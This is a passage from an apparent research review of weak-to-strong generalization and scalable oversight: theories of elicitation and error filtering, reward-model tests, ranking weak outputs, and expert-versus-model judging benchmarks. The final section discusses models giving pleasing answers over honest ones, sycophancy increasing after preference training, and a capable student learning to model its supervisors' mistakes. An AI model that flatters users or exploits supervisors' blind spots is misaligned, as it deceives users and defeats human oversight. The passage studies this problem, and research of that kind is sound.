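When the left side is positive, a small training step moves the student toward the correct parameters $v^*$. The constant $\mu$ measures how strongly the true pattern moves the student toward $v^*$, and $\phi$ limits how much the supervisor's mistakes can distort the gradient. The right side is positive as long as the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from $v^*$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.1$, the student is sure to improve until it comes within 0.2 of $v^*$, after which the supervisor's bias can stall it.

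The inequality holds only in a region around the correct parameters $v^*$. In high dimensions, a randomly initialized student almost certainly starts outside this region, at nearly 90° to $v^*$, and in this setting it fails to learn even from correct labels. Pretraining has to bring it close enough first. The proof guarantees the inequality only within 0.6° to 6.1° of $v^*$, depending on the function involved, so it covers only students that have nearly learned the concept already. Simulations suggest the region can extend to about 50°.

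To test the idea on language models, Yao, Wang and colleagues examined hundreds of saved checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints did not outperform their weak supervisors but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. The gains also correlated with how clearly a checkpoint represented concepts as directions in its internal activity.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how much supervision elicitation needs. Their student is a small neural network that learns a reward. It already represents a group of $s$ dimensions that contains the relevant feature, but not the feature itself. The number of examples it needs grows as $s^{3/2}$ and does not depend on the total number of dimensions, $d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same rough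 count, training the weak model can take around ten billion. The student also keeps its other skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on exact rewards can destroy those that resemble the target.

But the theorem guarantees only that the student's error will be about as low as the weak model's. It therefore explains how a weak supervisor can easily bring out a feature in the student, but not how the student would come to represent that feature better than the supervisor does. The experiments that support it use synthetic data.

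Another group of theories says that the student fails to learn some of its supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for students that can represent only some patterns. They split the supervisor's error into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't. With squared errors,

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2,$$

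where $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student beats its supervisor when $\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ is larger than $A$.

Li and Cai describe two cases where the supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the students' errors are 3 and 6. These errors would arise if $A$ is 2 and the student can represent 1 unit of the supervisor's error in the first case and 4 units in the second. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how useful its labels will be.

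In the formula, $A$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ are both zero for a student that can represent every pattern. With enough labels, such a student reproduces its supervisor exactly, because its capacity no longer filters anything out. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a shortage of labels can do this filtering instead. In its simplest setting, teacher and student have equal capacity and train in the same way, and the student overtakes the teacher only when the number of labels falls in an intermediate range. With fewer labels the student learns too little of the true pattern, and with more it also learns the teacher's errors. The paper cites a large study of distillation in which more teacher-labelled examples eventually erased the student's advantage in language models too.

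Someone therefore has to decide how much to train the student, and unlabelled data may not be enough for that. Li and Cai construct two scenarios in which the supervisors, the inputs and the resulting students look identical, yet a given supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other. Any procedure without correct labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two scenarios. Comparing supervisors doesn't solve this, because comparison can't reveal a mistake they all share, and capable models share many mistakes. A few correct labels are enough, and in the theory the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are to choose between and how clear the difference is, not on the size of the student. For the hardest tasks, though, even a few correct labels may be unavailable.

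### Testing reward models on other preferences

Most tests of weak labels use the same kind of data for training and testing. A reward model in use would have to score responses to new prompts, including new kinds of response, so Le and colleagues tested weak labels when the preference data changes between training and testing. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Within each group, the datasets differ in their prompts, response style and judges.

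For each dataset, they trained a small supervisor on half the data with correct labels, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8B student on those labels. They then tested the student on unseen examples from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the group. They ran this with a Llama pair (1B and 8B) and a Qwen3 pair (1.7B and 8B), and averaged the results over three seeds.

They also tried their own method, ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal representation of a response moves away from that of a frozen pretrained copy. The table shows percentage points of accuracy, and its first two rows are averages of the published results.

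| | Weak labels alone | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over supervisor, same dataset | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Lead over supervisor, other datasets | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Distance below ceiling, same dataset | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Distance below ceiling, other datasets | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Part of that distance due to weak labels | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Le and colleagues conclude that a student can do well on its training dataset but fail on others. A student that falls only one point short on its training dataset falls more than six points short on others, which supports this conclusion. But most of the larger shortfall would remain if the labels were correct, because it comes from learning one set of preferences and being tested on another. Students trained only on weak labels still beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 combinations of training and test dataset, and their average lead was larger on unfamiliar data.

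The results vary widely between combinations. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets, scored 3.1 points below its supervisor on that dataset. ANCHOR raised the student slightly above the supervisor there but left it 2.6 points below on another dataset. On average, ANCHOR helped in both settings. This improvement fits the elicitation account, since ANCHOR works by preserving what the student learned in pretraining.

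All these supervisors were trained on correct labels, and the accuracy scores are based on recorded preferences. The test measures how well a student learns from a supervisor that is small but properly trained. People who supervise a superhuman model will not have been trained on correct labels.

### New ability or elicited ability

It is also unclear whether a student trained on preference pairs, with both answers worse than its own, gains a new ability or starts to use one it already had. Eliciting an existing ability might be enough for oversight, because a model beyond human level would already have the skill and its supervisors would only need to get the model to use it. But if preference pairs can only elicit abilities, they can't give the most capable model any that it didn't gain in pretraining.

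Several results in earlier sections look like elicitation. The student in the bold-section test could already write bold text. Some of the larger gains on competition maths came from models that had shown more mathematical skill at an earlier stage or in another mode. The Olmo 3 model's lead over its SFT version after 32 attempts is evidence against elicitation, but it isn't conclusive, because 32 attempts can easily miss a rare ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 3% chance of solving it within 32 attempts and a 63% chance within a thousand.

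Testing with thousands of attempts would help, at least on problems where a lucky guess is unlikely. The checkpoint method of Yao, Wang and colleagues is another option. An experimenter could train a series of Olmo checkpoints on the same preference pairs and separately measure what each checkpoint can do when given worked examples or a little training on correct answers. If the pairs mainly elicit skills the model already has, they should help only at checkpoints where those other methods also elicit the skill.

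The most direct test of elicitation would use a skill that the student can't have learned before, such as calculation in an invented notation with its own rules. The experimenter would train two small models on the rules, one better than the other, and then train a large student to prefer the better model's answers. The student would need some initial ability, perhaps from a little training on the rules, to start ahead of the small models. If preference training then enabled it to solve kinds of problem that it had never solved in thousands of earlier attempts, and a control with reversed labels did not improve in this way, elicitation would be a poor explanation. None of the preference-pair experiments in the earlier sections controls the student's prior knowledge like this.

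The theories also predict different results for such a test. If weak supervision only elicits skills the student already has, it should do little for an invented skill. Filtering could still help, since the linear models in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* improve on their teachers without pretraining. Goel and colleagues suggest that weak supervisors also add knowledge. In their explanation, a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a 70% accurate supervisor because the two have different knowledge.

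### Who puts weak outputs in order

Preference pairs built from weak outputs need no judge only if something else determines which output in each pair is preferred. The size heuristic prefers the output of the larger model. People trust this heuristic because larger models have repeatedly done better on benchmarks with known answers, so it still depends indirectly on supervision.

Larger models do not always score higher on benchmarks. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, Geng and colleagues report a score of 25.3 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and only 14.1 for the 1.5B model. A developer who ranked answers to such questions by model size would label the worse model's answers as better. The developer could discover this mistake only because DROP has an answer key. On a task that nobody can grade, a developer would have to assume that the larger model gives better answers.

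Agreement with a judge is limited evidence that the size heuristic picks the better response. GPT-4o usually agreed with the heuristic, but Geng and colleagues also cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time. A larger model may also be better at something other than the task, such as sounding convincing, and a judge who can't check the content could prefer its response for that reason.

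Geng and colleagues propose two other ways to obtain an order, which they leave for future work. One is to deliberately damage existing answers, and the other is to have people lightly edit a weak model's answers.

Deliberately damaging an answer is an easy way to make a preference pair with a reliable ranking. Removing a necessary step from a proof nearly always makes it worse, and the person or program that removes the step doesn't have to understand the rest. D-REX showed that this can work outside language, using random actions to do the damage. In the closest test with language models, contrasting a correct hint with a wrong one brought only a small gain and required correct solutions.

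This approach teaches the student to avoid only the kinds of damage someone thought to introduce. Suppose a model gets 30% of its proofs wrong because it chooses a bad strategy and 2% because of slips in algebra. Pairs made by inserting algebra slips could raise its success rate by at most two points, however many pairs there are. Capable models rarely make the crude mistakes that are easiest to insert, and someone would have to find their subtle mistakes before imitating them.

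Light edits work in the other direction: a person makes a poor answer slightly better. The two versions share nearly all their style, which removes many of the shortcuts a student could learn from pairs written by two different generators. The editor has to recognise an improvement but doesn't have to write a complete answer. When the work is far beyond the editor's ability, however, the only safe edits may be to clarity or small factual errors, and the student would learn those kinds of improvement.

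Near-identical answers may also cause problems in training. A small edit leaves most of the text unchanged, so many edited pairs might score high on Razin and colleagues' similarity measure, which is a sign that training may make the chosen response less likely. Developers could compute these scores before training and discard the pairs that score highest. None of the experiments described here trains a student on light human edits, let alone a student more capable than its editors.

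### Comparing work that is hard to judge

People could also rank weak outputs by comparing them directly, as in ordinary preference data. This works if comparing two pieces of difficult work is much easier than producing one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experts and models compare research proposals in AI safety, where no answer key exists.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

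At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After discussion, and counting only judgments that the researcher was strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts would match those labels 77% of the time. A stricter measure, which uses only researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers 50 of the pairs.

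Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, matched 60% of the labels, plus or minus about ten points, so its true rate could be close to chance. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

The errors were partly systematic. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched 69% of labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of labels on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

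The effect of such errors on preference tuning depends on whether they are random. Per hundred labels, a labeler that is right 60% of the time gives 20 more correct labels than wrong ones, and one that is right 77% of the time gives 54 more. If the errors are random, about seven times as many pairs, $(54/20)^2$, would make up for the difference. The students that learned from pairs of wrong answers also gained from quite inaccurate labels. But a consistent bias doesn't average out. A student trained on these models' verdicts would learn to write proposals that closely follow the question, whether or not the research was worth doing.

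Both the experts and the models might do better with more resources. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objects that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 wrote few tokens and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule in the paper. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed.

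Models do much better when they can test their judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight numerically scored machine-learning problems. Each participant chose the experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

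The two benchmarks test different skills, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the *TASTE* paper, so the contrast isn't a controlled comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn note that they designed their tasks to be easy to check and to give quick feedback. Where such feedback exists, it can also rank the responses in a preference pair, so developers don't need the size heuristic. Research proposals in AI safety are closer to the case scalable oversight is meant for, and even the experts agreed only on the clearest pairs of proposals.

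### Superhuman students and the question of goals

Geng and colleagues suggest that people might one day train a superhuman model on preferences between human-level answers. People can often order such answers reliably, and the student would not have to imitate either one. But so far the students have been models of modest size, and people could grade all the tests. In the logistic proof, a student's gain from a given pair of teachers also shrinks quickly as the student improves, so the difference between a fair human answer and a good one may be of little use to a model far ahead of both.

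Formal mathematics offers a way to test this, because a program can check proofs that no person could have written. An experimenter could build pairs from human-level proofs, use them to train a model that already writes better ones, and run the checker only at the end to count how many harder theorems the model proves. The experimenter would have to fix the stopping point and other settings beforehand, since using the checker's results to choose them would make the checker a source of supervision. A positive result would still be evidence only about a field in which correctness is exact.

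Goals are a separate problem from skills. A model may know how to give an honest answer and still give a pleasing one instead. Nearly all the benchmarks in the delta learning experiments measure what a student can do, and the size heuristic also ranks models by ability. Nobody has shown that larger models also have better goals. Sycophancy rose after training on Qwen3 pairs, which shows that a more capable source can pass on a worse habit. Training on correctly ranked but unsafe answers also made Olmo less safe.

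The theories of weak labels don't settle the question either. Elicitation would help if the student already understood what its supervisors wanted and their labels led it to use that understanding. But a very capable student could also represent what its supervisors would mark as right, including their mistakes. Predicting the supervisors' judgments fits the labels better than predicting the truth, because it reproduces the wrong labels too. In Li and Cai's terms, the supervisors' errors then lie within what the student can represent, and it inherits them. The two kinds of prediction differ only on answers that the supervisors would misjudge, and by definition the supervisors can't identify those answers.
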